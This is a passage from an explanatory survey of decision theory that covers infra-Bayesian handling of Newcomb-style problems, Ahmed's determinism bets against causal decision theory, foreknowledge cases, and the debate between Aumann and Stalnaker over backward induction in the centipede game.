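One-boxing is worth min($1,000,000, ∞) = $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth min(∞, $1,000) = $1,000, so the agent takes one box. She never expects to reach Nirvana, because she assumes the worst and therefore disregards any environment that would be infinitely good for her. An infinitely bad payoff would work just as well for an agent who always assumed the best.

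Striking out the two cells, as Oesterheld's principle about impossible outcomes would suggest, seems more direct than putting infinities in them so that the agent ignores them. The advantage of using infinities is that each environment responds only to what the agent does and never to her policy, as in ordinary theories of learning. This method also avoids the counterpossibles that FDT needs, because the agent evaluates two-boxing by considering an environment in which the predictor expected it, and two-boxing is consistent with everything in that environment. But somebody still has to specify what the predictor does in each environment, because the method evaluates policies under a rule such as A or B and does not determine which rule the predictor uses.

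A commenter asked Larsen whether this is just evidential decision theory (EDT) with zero credence in wrong predictions. Larsen agreed that it is in Newcomb's problem, but said the two differ in counterfactual mugging. In that problem, the predictor asks for $100 on tails, and on heads gives $10,000 to any agent it expected to pay. An EDT agent refuses after seeing tails, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent evaluates whole policies. If the agent's policy is to pay, an environment where the predictor expected a refusal gives the agent an even chance of Nirvana, so that environment can't be the worst case. Paying is then worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. Refusing is worth nothing by the same reasoning, so the agent pays.

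### Predictions that nothing can falsify

The method works in counterfactual mugging because the coin lands tails half the time, so a wrong prediction can be exposed. In transparent Newcomb under rule A, a wrong prediction may have no chance of being exposed. Each column of this table gives the payoffs, in dollars, in an environment where the predictor has predicted the policy named at the top.

| Agent's policy | one/one predicted | one/two predicted | two/one predicted | two/two predicted | Worst case |
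|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| one/two | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| two/one | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| two/two | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

By this method one/two and two/two tie for best, although under rule A one/two actually earns $1,000,000 and two/two earns $1,000. Consider a one/two agent in the last environment. The predictor wrongly predicts two/two and so leaves the box empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both boxes, as a two/two agent would. The predictor was wrong only about what the agent would do in front of a full box, which the agent never sees. Larsen explains that the trick forces the predicted policy to match the real one only in the branch of events that occurs.

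Parfit's hitchhiker with an infallible driver has the same flaw. A man who would pay has to consider an environment in which the driver expects him to refuse. She leaves him in the desert, and nothing he does there can show that she was wrong. A man who would pay and a man who would refuse both lose 1,000,000 in the worst case, so the method gives no reason to be someone who pays. Leong's solution does give a reason, because the driver's prediction must match the man's response to the city whether or not he gets there.

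Under rule B, the method finds the best policy, two/one, which is worth $1,001,000 in the worst case. If the predictor wrongly expects this agent to take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, she leaves it empty. The agent then takes one box, which contradicts the prediction and sends the agent to Nirvana. If the predictor wrongly expects one/one, she fills the box and the agent takes both, which also contradicts the prediction. So a small change in the rule can determine whether the method finds the best policy.

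Gelb separates these cases with a condition called pseudocausality. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy P such that any other policy is also optimal if all its possible courses of events are consistent with P. Rule A fails this test when P is one/two, because a two/two agent always sees an empty box and takes both, as a one/two agent would on seeing an empty box, yet two/two is not optimal. It also fails when P is one/one, because a two/one agent sees an empty box and takes it alone, as a one/one agent would. Larsen treats pseudocausality as the theory's standard of a fair problem, which leaves open whether a theory's standard of fairness may exclude the cases the theory gets wrong.

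Larsen also describes a repair in which the predictor makes a mistake about how to fill the box with probability ε. The agent might then see either a full box or an empty one, whatever the predictor expected. Her choice might therefore reveal any difference between her policy and the predicted one, and even a tiny chance of an infinite payoff has infinite expected value. Every entry in the table becomes infinite except the four in which the prediction is right. The agent chooses one/two as long as ε is small. The repair requires an infinite payoff, because no finite payoff would be large enough for every possible ε.

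### Replacing the infinite payoff

The 2025 version of the theory, presented in the fifth part of Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, does not use infinite payoffs. Probabilities can add up to less than 1, and Gelb interprets the missing amount as the probability of a logical contradiction. When an action contradicts the prediction, the course of events stops and its probability is removed from the total. Outcomes have losses between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss. The missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradiction counts as a loss of 0, the same as the best possible outcome.

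Gelb applies this to XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. The blackmailer's letter says that either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay. The blackmailer sends it only if it is true, so an owner who would pay receives it only when there are no termites, and an owner who would refuse receives it only when there are.

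| Owner's policy | Expected loss if the blackmailer predicts she will pay | Expected loss if the blackmailer predicts she will refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The $0 arises because, when the blackmailer expects a refusal, an owner who pays gets the letter only if she has termites. Her payment then contradicts the prediction, so the calculation leaves out the 1% chance of a ruined house. This makes the environment look excellent, so an agent who assumes the worst ignores it. That agent refuses to pay, which is also the better policy when the blackmailer predicts correctly. EDT recommends paying in this case.

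Removing the infinity makes the noisy version of rule A harder to solve. In Gelb's version, the predictor fills the box with probability ε even when she predicts that the agent would take both on seeing it full. The loss is 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.999 for $1,000, and 1 for nothing. If the predictor expects two/two, then:

- A one/two agent usually sees an empty box and gets $1,000. With probability ε she sees a full box and takes one, and that probability disappears. Her expected loss is 0.999 × (1 − ε).
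- A two/two agent also usually gets $1,000. With probability ε she gets $1,001,000, which has a loss of 0. Her expected loss is also 0.999 × (1 − ε).

The agent is still indifferent after a single play. Repetition breaks the tie, because one contradiction removes the probability of the whole series. If the predictor wrongly expects two/two every time, a one/two agent has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the probability left after n plays. With ε at 1%, this is about 37% after 100 plays and less than 1% after 500. Gelb shows that with enough plays one/two becomes the best policy and its average loss approaches that of winning $1,000,000 each time. A theorem extends this to other pseudocausal problems, but it covers agents who give great weight to later plays, so it doesn't help someone who faces the boxes only once.

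The tie also depends on how we measure losses. If we add 1 to the loss of every outcome and set ε to 0.01, the worst case for one/two is 0.99 × 1.999, or about 1.979. For two/two it is about 1.989, because the full box now has a loss of 1 instead of 0, so the agent prefers one/two after a single play. In ordinary expected utility theory, adding the same amount to every outcome never changes a choice, but it does here because the added loss doesn't apply to probability that disappears. A larger added loss makes a contradiction look better by comparison, much as the infinite payoff did.

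*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working program of this kind. It handles Newcomb's problem without an infinite payoff or disappearing probability, by letting the agent's set of beliefs depend directly on the policy she is evaluating. The transparent box contains $1 and the opaque one contains $10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Increasing p raises the chance of getting the $10 but lowers the chance of getting the $1, so one-boxing is best if 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. In simulations, the program found the best policy both above and below that threshold.

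The program started with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn about the problem. The large box was also opaque, so the simulations did not include a prediction about what an agent would do if she saw something that she never actually sees.

Aryal and colleagues also measured how much an agent loses by assuming the worst. In their test, an agent chooses repeatedly between two levers, and in dangerous worlds the lever that pays more often can also lose the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a dangerous world. When 99% of worlds were dangerous and an ordinary Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, the ordinary agent's median shortfall from the best possible policy was about 610, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the ordinary agent knew this, its median shortfall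 was 0.4, compared with about 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

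## What if acting otherwise would contradict the past or the laws of nature?

Perfect predictors are imaginary, but many people believe in determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at any one time together settle everything that happens. Suppose they are right, and you walk to an appointment instead of taking the bus. You don't take the bus in any possible world with our past and our laws. If the past and the laws count as stipulations, taking the bus violates the setup just as two-boxing does when the box is full, and so does every other option anyone has ever rejected.

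Unlike an agent who sees the million in transparent Newcomb, a determinist deciding how to travel doesn't know which of her two options is ruled out. She knows only that the past and the laws of nature rule out one of them. She can give both a substantial probability, so EDT can evaluate both. CDT has more trouble, because it relies on what would happen if she took the option she won't take.

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, describes a conflict between three claims that all sound true. Suppose you walked. If you had taken the bus, (1) no law of nature would have been broken, (2) the universe would not have begun differently, and (3) something would have been different. But if the laws and the beginning had been the same, everything else would have been the same too, and you would still have walked. Most theorists reject (1) or (2). Arif Ahmed devised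 two bets to show the problems this causes for CDT.

### Betting on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is False* (Ahmed 2010), Billy offers a bet to Suzie, who believes that determinism is true and that she still chooses freely. She can raise or lower her hand, and either way she bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

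| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie cannot affect what the world was like in 10 million BC, so CDT uses the same credence p in P for both acts:

C(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

C(lower) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising her hand is worth $9 more than lowering it, whatever p is. But if she raises it, then the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this before she chooses. CDT therefore recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win, and Billy could take a dollar from her every time she agreed to play.

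A causal theorist might want to leave out the $10 and the −$10, since Suzie knows she will get neither, but *Causal Decision Theory is false* replies that CDT cannot do this. Suzie gives P some probability before she decides, and because P doesn't depend causally on whether she raises her hand, CDT uses the same probability for the case in which she raises it. A theory that left out the $10 would no longer hold fixed what her act does not cause.

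The bet has the structure of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where the distant past plays the role of the prediction. Ahmed accepts this but thinks his case is more persuasive, for two reasons. Many philosophers would take both boxes even from a perfect predictor, whereas everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, thought she should lower her hand. Also, far more sensible people believe in determinism than in a supernatural predictor.

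Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, is less sure, and if anything leans towards raising the hand, because P is in effect a prediction that Suzie can do nothing about. Schwarz also points out that the answer depends on how Billy settles the bet. Nobody can inspect the world of 10 million BC, so he might look at her hand and infer whether P is true. Raising it then costs her $1 and lowering it wins her $1 whatever the past was like, so CDT agrees that she should lower it. For CDT to disagree, the payoff has to depend on the past itself, for instance because Suzie cares whether P is true. People's reactions to the Billy story may not carry over to that version.

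Ahmed's argument doesn't need strict determinism. Suppose probabilistic laws make some fact Q about the distant past 20% likely if Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while lowering pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT again prefers raising, because it leaves her $2 better off whether or not Q is true. But raising loses 20 cents on average (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1), while lowering gains 20 cents. Neither act contradicts the past or the laws, yet CDT and EDT still disagree, so striking out impossible outcomes can't be a complete answer to Ahmed.

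### Small miracles

CDT's verdict about Suzie depends on what would be true if she acted otherwise. On David Lewis's account, that is whatever is true in the closest possible worlds where she does. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, explains how Lewis measures closeness for an ordinary act in a deterministic world. The closest worlds match ours until shortly before the act. Then a small miracle happens, such as a neuron firing that did not fire in our world, after which events follow our laws again. The miracle violates our laws but not the laws of the world where it happens, because a regularity that has an exception in a world is not a law of that world.

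Suppose Suzie is going to lower her hand, so that P is true. In the closest worlds where she raises it, everything in 10 million BC is just as it was and P is still true, which is possible only because of the miracle. She would therefore have won $10 by raising her hand. Ahmed describes raising it as a bet, at odds of ten to one, that something will break the laws of nature in the next few minutes, even though she is certain that nothing will.

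In his second case, from *Causal Decision Theory* (2013), the bet is about the laws themselves. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, tell it as follows. (This is Timothy Luke Williamson, and not the Timothy Williamson who holds that all counterpossibles are true.) You are a scientist finishing a paper on a system of deterministic laws, L, and you are almost certain that L is true. You can endorse L or deny it, and you care only about being right. Obviously you should endorse it. But on Lewis's account, the two options compare like this if L is true:

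| What you will actually do | If you endorsed L | If you denied L |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | You would be right | You would be right |
| Deny L | You would be wrong | You would be wrong |

In the first row, it would take a miracle for you to deny L. The miracle would make L false, so your denial would be correct. In the second row, it would take a miracle for you to endorse L, so your endorsement would be mistaken. So if L is true, you would do equally well either way. If L is false, endorsing it would be correct only if denying it would be correct too. Denying L therefore never has a lower expected value than endorsing it, and CDT permits you to deny a theory you are 99% sure is true. Schwarz is unmoved by Suzie's case but considers this one the real challenge.

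### Changing the past instead

Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. On their view, if you had acted otherwise, the world would have been slightly different all the way back to its beginning. Kment notes that CDT then gives the answers Ahmed wants in both cases. Dorr argues that these would be tiny differences in how atoms are arranged, which nobody cares about.

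A bet can give someone a reason to care about the past or the laws. In one of Gallow's cases, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in state c. Bet *a* pays $10 if the universe began in c and nothing otherwise. Bet *b* pays $1 if it began in c and $11 otherwise. If you are going to take *a*, you will get $10, but if you had taken *b*, the universe would have begun differently and you would have got $11. If you are going to take *b*, you will get $1, but if you had taken *a*, you would have got nothing. Either way *b* looks better by $1, so CDT recommends it. Anyone who follows CDT therefore gets $1 when she could have had $10. On Lewis's account, the same thing happens with a bet on whether there will ever be a miracle.

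Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* accepts that if you acted otherwise, either the laws or the past would be different, though you cannot cause that difference. Hedden concludes that you should evaluate an act by what would happen if you did it, whether or not the act would cause it. Schwarz finds it hard to see why something the act doesn't cause would make the act any good. If Suzie lowered her hand, a past she likes would have occurred, but not because she lowered it, so she would deserve no credit for that past.

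### Keeping both fixed

Williamson and Sandgren would hold both the past and the laws fixed. The closest worlds in which you act otherwise are then impossible worlds, with our past and laws but an act that these rule out. The impossibility has to be limited, so a world where you deny L in violation of the laws is fairly close to ours, while a world where every statement is true is very far away. On this view, L has the same truth value whichever act you consider, so endorsing it is worth your credence in L, say 0.99, and denying it is worth 0.01.

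Williamson and Sandgren offer readers who distrust impossible worlds a second way to get the same numbers, which is to read the bet as being about whether L is true of the actual world. If L is true here, that remains a fact about this world even when we consider another world in which you act differently. Someone could insist that the bet is simply on L. Williamson and Sandgren would then deny that it is a coherent decision, because the way your acts lead to outcomes would depend on which act you chose.

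Holding both fixed brings back the trouble with Suzie's bet. Suppose a physicist friend tells you that if L is true, it determines that you will not endorse it. You are still 99% sure of L, so the repaired theory still recommends endorsing it, although you could then be right only by breaking a law. Even more strangely, the second route leads CDT to recommend a bet that nobody can win. The bet costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you actually don't. If q is your credence that you won't take it, CDT values taking it at 100q − 10(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is above one in eleven, as it is for people who rarely gamble.

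For these cases they rely on a theory from an earlier paper, *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020), in which the agent ignores any outcome that she knows would break a law of nature. For each act, she sets aside the states in which performing it would break a law, rescales her credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as in CDT. Suzie then considers only the loss of $1 if she raises her hand and only the gain of $1 if she lowers it. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, no outcome would break a law, so the agent still takes both boxes.

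Sandgren and Williamson leave open how sure the agent has to be that an outcome is unlawful. If she must be certain, the slightest doubt reverses the advice to Suzie. If a high credence is enough, the theory needs a threshold. They also consider requiring knowledge. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the theory recommends two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem, as Sandgren and Williamson want it to. In one version that looks difficult, the predictor deduces your choice from the past and the laws. If you know this, you know that finding a million after taking both boxes would break a law, so you ignore that outcome. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000.

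Gallow also wants to say that neither the laws nor the past would have been different, but without using impossible worlds. On Gallow's theory, a counterfactual about an act is true if some correct causal model implies it when you set the act to the relevant value. One correct model contains your bet and whether there is ever a miracle, with no arrow between them, so changing the bet leaves the laws intact. Another contains your bet and the initial conditions, and changing the bet leaves those intact too. No correct model contains all three, because a model's variables must be able to take any combination of values, and the laws and the initial conditions together fix your bet. You can therefore say that the laws would have been the same, and you can say that the past would have been, but you can't combine the two claims into one. CDT then recommends the $10 bet in both of Gallow's cases.

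The last of Schwarz's eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* concerns combined bets. One deal pays you $1 if there is no miracle and costs you $1 if there is. Another pays you $1 if the initial conditions were c and costs you $1 if they weren't. On Gallow's theory, you should accept each. A merged deal pays you $2 if you would win both bets, nothing if you would win only one, and costs you $2 if you would lose both. (Schwarz's payoffs are slightly different and aren't the exact sum of the first two deals, but this doesn't affect the objection.) No correct model covers the merged deal, so the theory doesn't determine whether you should accept it, even though it amounts to two deals that you should accept.

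Another of Schwarz's objections is more damaging, because it describes a case where the theory gives a wrong answer. Suppose the laws contain a number that could have been 0 or 1 and is in fact 1, but the model includes only the vaguer claim that the laws have this general form. That claim and the initial conditions do not fix your bet, so the model can include all three. Suppose also that if the number had been 0, the same initial conditions would have led to a history in which some famous event never happened and you bet that it never happened. Gallow's rules then wrongly imply that if you had bet against the event, you would have won.

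### What a causal theorist has to give up

EDT and the standard versions of CDT all value an act by the probabilities you have on supposing that you perform it. They differ only in the kind of supposition they use. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory that values acts this way can satisfy a causal theorist in both of two problems.

Let D be a deterministic theory that you think more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, determines that you raise your hand now. In the first problem, raising your hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. In the second, you get a large prize if H is true, whatever you do, and a small one for keeping your hand down. A causal theorist wants you to raise your hand in the first problem. In the second, she wants you to keep it down, just as she wants you to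 take both boxes. The proof compares probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand (R) with probabilities on the supposition that you keep it down (K):

1. To endorse D in the first problem, you need R(D) to be greater than K(not D).
2. To keep your hand down in the second problem, however large the large prize and however small the small one, you need R(H) to be no greater than K(H).
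3. If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true as well. So R(D) is no greater than R(H).
4. If you keep your hand down, H and D cannot both be true. So K(H) is no greater than K(not D).
5. By steps 3, 2 and 4, R(D) is no greater than K(not D), which contradicts step 1.

Elga's proof assumes that you suppose in the same way in both problems. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, tries to avoid its conclusion by questioning what it assumes about the probabilities a causal theorist must use. Anyone who accepts the assumption must give up either endorsing D or keeping the hand down.

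Kment gives up the second. His rule is to evaluate an option by the possible worlds where you take it and where every fact that your decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. Those facts include the past and the laws. If they determine what you do, then no such world exists for an option you will reject, so Kment adds that you should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. When Suzie considers raising her hand, she assumes that the past and the laws allow it. On that assumption, P is false and she loses $1. By the same reasoning, she gains $1 by lowering it.

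Kment's rule gives the same values as EDT if you are sure that unaffected facts determine your act, the same values as CDT if you are sure that they don't, and an average of the two if you are unsure. In the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor you think 99% reliable, a convinced determinist should therefore value one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, while a convinced indeterminist should take both boxes for the extra $1,000, even if the boxes and the predictor are the same for both of them. A causal theorist will object that Drescher's friend, who can see into the opaque box, would tell either of them to take both. Kment replies that the dominance principle behind this advice fails for independent reasons, and proposes a restricted version. Where the laws are only probabilistic, his rule gives the same values as CDT, so by his rule Suzie should raise her hand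 in Ahmed's second version of her bet and lose 20 cents on average.

One could also deny that Suzie has a decision to make. Howard Sobel argued that an agent who thinks her act predetermined cannot consistently regard both acts as open. His argument resembles Leong's about transparent Newcomb, and it proves too much, since it implies that a determinist never has a decision to make. Joyce says, more carefully, that a problem is not a genuine choice when it has to be framed in terms of states that each allow only one act. Suzie's bet has to be framed that way because her payoff depends on what determines her act, whereas you can describe the choice of whether to carry an umbrella without mentioning what determines it.

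Sandgren and Williamson answer with a problem that has three acts, where each state rules out one of them. The agent could receive the bracketed payoffs only if a law of nature were broken.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | (100) | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10 | (0) | 10 |
| Act C | 10 | 10 | (0) |

You have a genuine choice in every state by Joyce's standard. CDT recommends A if you think state 1 is more than 10% likely, but A can only bring you 0, while B and C can only bring you 10. It seems wrong to say that there is nothing you should do here, and just as wrong to count the payoff of 100, which you can never get.

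### When a crystal ball shows the outcome

The past and the laws settle what Suzie will do, but nobody has told her what that is. An agent with a reliable crystal ball, by contrast, has some information about how things will turn out. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of the future that is caused by the future events. A crystal ball provides it, since the future event causes the image, but Newcomb's predictor does not have it, because your choice does not cause her forecast.

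Lewis called such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". They are a problem for his own theory, which, as Gallow reads it, evaluates an act by the objective chances of its results at the time of choice. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin and offers you, for $1, a ticket that pays $3 on tails. The crystal ball shows heads. The chance of tails is still one half, so on this reading buying the ticket has an expected value of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 and you should buy it, although you know you will lose your dollar.

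Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern have each proposed a decision theory that departs from orthodox CDT only when the agent has foreknowledge. Jack Spencer denies that certain kinds of foreknowledge are possible, because he thinks they would otherwise yield counterexamples to CDT. Even if Spencer is right, some cases would remain. Gallow points out that someone who thinks foreknowledge is impossible can accept that an agent might reasonably take seriously the possibility that she has it, and that agent would still need advice.

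Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT. According to Gallow, some of the supposed problems are faults in a particular account of what it is to suppose an act, and others are old problems in a new form. Gallow allows that Lewis's version may have a fault of the first kind. In one of Gallow's cases, it is Christmas Eve and there are two wrapped presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, and you don't know which is which. You can put a decorative sticker on either present. An oracle who sees the future tells you that the present you put the sticker on contains the toy. Should you put it on your own?

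According to EDT, you should, since your present contains the toy if you do and coal if you don't. According to CDT, it makes no difference, because a sticker can't change what is in a box. If your present contains coal, putting the sticker on it would contradict the oracle's announcement. Gallow holds the contents of the boxes fixed and gives up the truth of the announcement, because the announcement is an effect of where you put the sticker and the contents are not. One could instead hold the announcement fixed, since you heard it before you acted, and conclude that the toy would have been in your present.

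Gallow compares this to a simpler case with an ordinary predictor. Two boxes, Lefty and Righty, each hold $100 if the predictor expected you to take Lefty and $10 if she expected you to take Righty. A follower of EDT would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty. A friend who can see into the boxes would think this absurd, because Righty contains just as much. By leaning towards Lefty, you control how much money you expect to find, which is easy to confuse with controlling how much is there. Gallow thinks people who want to put the sticker on their own present make the same mistake.

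This is persuasive if you already take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If you don't, you will notice that everyone who hears the oracle and puts the sticker on their own present gets the toy, and that nobody who puts it on their sister's does. Gallow's argument shows that the two disputes are alike but doesn't help settle either.

The comparison is less helpful when the crystal ball shows you something that your own choice could bring about or prevent. Sandgren and Williamson mention an oracle who tells you that you will not survive tomorrow's battle. They tentatively suggest that you might ignore every outcome in which you survive, as Suzie ignores the $10. If you do, hiding in the cellar looks no safer than leading the charge. Yet the oracle may have foreseen your death only because you were going to lead the charge, perhaps after reasoning in just this way. Suzie's case is different because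 nothing she does now will have caused the state of the world in 10 million BC.

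## What should players believe after a move the theory of the game excludes?

Suzie has to evaluate an act of her own that the past may rule out. In a game, you may also have to respond to another player's move that the theory of the game excludes. Game theorists often assume that the players have *common knowledge* of one another's rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This assumption sometimes implies that a player will not make a certain move. But we still have to work out how the others would reply to it, because their reply is what makes it a bad move.

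The usual example is Robert Rosenthal's centipede game. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, analyses versions of different lengths. In the three-move version, Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and each can stop the game or continue.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at her second move | 4 | 3 |
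| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

*Backward induction* solves the game from the end. At her second move, Ann would stop, because stopping gives her 4 and continuing gives her 3. Bob foresees this, so he expects 3 from continuing and would stop for 4. Ann foresees that, so she expects 1 from continuing and stops at once for 2. Both would do better if each continued once.

Now suppose that Ann continues. In their lecture course *Epistemic Game Theory*, Pacuit and Roy (2012) ask what Bob should think of her in a game like this one. She may have made a mistake, or she may be rational but doubt that Bob is rational or that he expects her to be rational later. In either case, rationality is not common knowledge.

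Bob's best reply depends on which explanation he believes. Let r be his credence that Ann would continue again at her second move. Stopping gives him 4, and continuing gives him an expected 3(1 − r) + 6r = 3 + 3r, so he should continue if r is more than one third. If he believes Ann is rational and has merely misjudged him, r is 0 and he should stop. If he believes she is prone to mistakes, r could be high enough for him to continue.

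Ann can make the same kind of calculation. If q is her credence that Bob would continue, then continuing now and stopping later gives her an expected payoff of 1 + 3q, which is more than 2 if q is above one third. So she could rationally continue in the hope that Bob will think she is irrational. If Bob sees through this, he will conclude that she is rational and stop. Rosenthal thought each player should assign subjective probabilities to all the later moves, as in a decision problem for one person. The calculation can then use r and q, but the rules of the game and the assumption of rationality do not obviously determine what they should be.

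### Does the assumption undermine itself?

Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen if she left it. Leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore this evidence of her irrationality when planning their reply. A model of the players therefore has to allow for irrational behaviour, even if nobody ever behaves irrationally.

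Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, reaches a similar conclusion. Rationality may be common belief when a game starts, but it cannot remain common belief after every possible sequence of moves. Because that common belief might break down, a player can have good reason to depart from backward induction. Reny (1992), in *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, imagines a book called "Theory of Games" that anyone can consult to find the rational move, and asks whether it could ever recommend anything but backward induction. In the centipede game, the book would need an entry for Bob, who would consult it only after Ann had ignored its recommendation to her.

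Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, raise the objection for a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Backward induction tells both players to defect in every round. But if you cooperated in the first round, your partner could no longer take your rationality for granted, so you can't assume he would defect in later rounds.

Cristina Bicchieri added that players can know too much for backward induction to work. Suppose Bob knows that Ann is rational but doesn't know what she knows about him. If she continues, he can conclude that she has misjudged him and still expect her to stop at her second move, so backward induction works. If their rationality is common knowledge, he can't explain her move this way without giving up something he was supposed to know.

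Against these critics, Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that backward induction does follow. In his model, each state of the world includes a complete strategy for every player, which specifies a move even at points that play never gets to. A player is rational at some point in the game if she does not know of a strategy that would pay her more from there on. She is *substantively* rational if this holds at every point where she might have to move, including those she knows play will not reach. For the centipede game, the proof is short:

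1. Ann is rational at her second move, so her strategy is to stop there.
2. Bob knows this and is rational at his move, so his strategy is to stop.
3. Ann knows this and is rational at her first move, so she stops.

In this proof, Bob chooses his whole strategy using what he knows at the start, before anything has surprised him. Binmore accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but doubts that Aumann has the right model. By Binmore's account, Aumann insists that his theorem has no implications for what players would do off the predicted path. Binmore replies that, if so, the theorem can't show that staying on the path is rational either.

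Aumann thinks this objection is unsound, and his 1998 note also tries to avoid it. The note assumes common knowledge only of *material* rationality, which requires players to be rational at the moves they actually make. In any state where play reaches Ann's second move, she stops there. Bob knew that she would, so he gave up 4 to get 3, which is irrational. No such state is therefore possible. In any state where Bob gets to move, then, he stops. Ann knew that he would, so she gave up 2 to get 1, which is also irrational. Ann must therefore stop at once.

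Nobody in this proof considers what would happen after a move that no one makes. The proof shows that Ann stops, but it doesn't give her a reason to. To know that continuing would leave her with 1, she would have to know how Bob would reply, and material rationality doesn't constrain a reply he never makes. Binmore's complaint therefore still applies. Aumann also acknowledges that the shortcut works for the centipede game but not for every game.

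Even there, he has to judge Bob's rationality by what Bob knows when he moves, not at the start. Suppose Bob plans to continue but can't tell in advance which of two strategies Ann has. She may continue and then stop at her second move, in which case Bob's plan loses him 1. Or she may stop at once, with a strategy that would have her continue at her second move if she reached it. Continuing would then bring Bob 6 if he got to move, but he doesn't. Judged by what he knows before the game, Bob counts as rational, because he doesn't know that stopping is better. But that is only because of the case in which he never moves, and he can rule that case out once he sees Ann continue.

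### Two theorems that seem to conflict

Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, recalls a 1998 round table at which Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Robert Stalnaker then stated a theorem that it does not. Although they seemed to be using the same definitions, both theorems are correct.

Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, calls for a clearer account of how players reason about situations they know will not occur. Pacuit and Roy present his counterexample with a game in which Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. At each move the player can stop or continue, and both players always get the same amount. If Ann stops at her first move, each gets 2. If Bob stops, each gets 1. If Ann stops at her second move, each gets nothing, and if nobody stops, each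 gets 3. By backward induction, both players should continue at every move.

Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann will stop at once, that Bob would stop if he got to move, and that Ann would continue if she got a second move. Ann's strategy is rational at both points. If she continued at her first move, Bob would stop and she would get only 1, while continuing at her second move would get her 3 instead of nothing. Bob will never get to move, so whether he is rational depends on how we evaluate the choice he would have made.

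Aumann would judge Bob by what he knows now. Bob knows that Ann would continue at her second move, and so that continuing would bring him 3 and stopping only 1. By this standard he is irrational, and the example does not contradict Aumann's theorem. Stalnaker would judge Bob by what he would believe if Ann had actually continued. Bob was certain that she would stop, so having been wrong about her once, he might now think that she would stop at her second move and leave him with nothing. If he thought this more than two-thirds likely, stopping would maximise his expected payoff. On this view he is rational, everyone knows it, and Ann still stops at once.

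Halpern traced the disagreement to whether players revise their beliefs about one another at points that play does not reach. As Pacuit and Roy explain, he added a condition to Stalnaker's model under which Ann's surprising move cannot lead Bob to consider possible anything about the rest of the game that he had ruled out before it. With this condition, common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction. Stalnaker's example violates this condition because Bob was certain that Ann would continue at her second move, but would lose that certainty if he saw her surprising first move. In Aumann's model, beliefs about the rest of the game never change.

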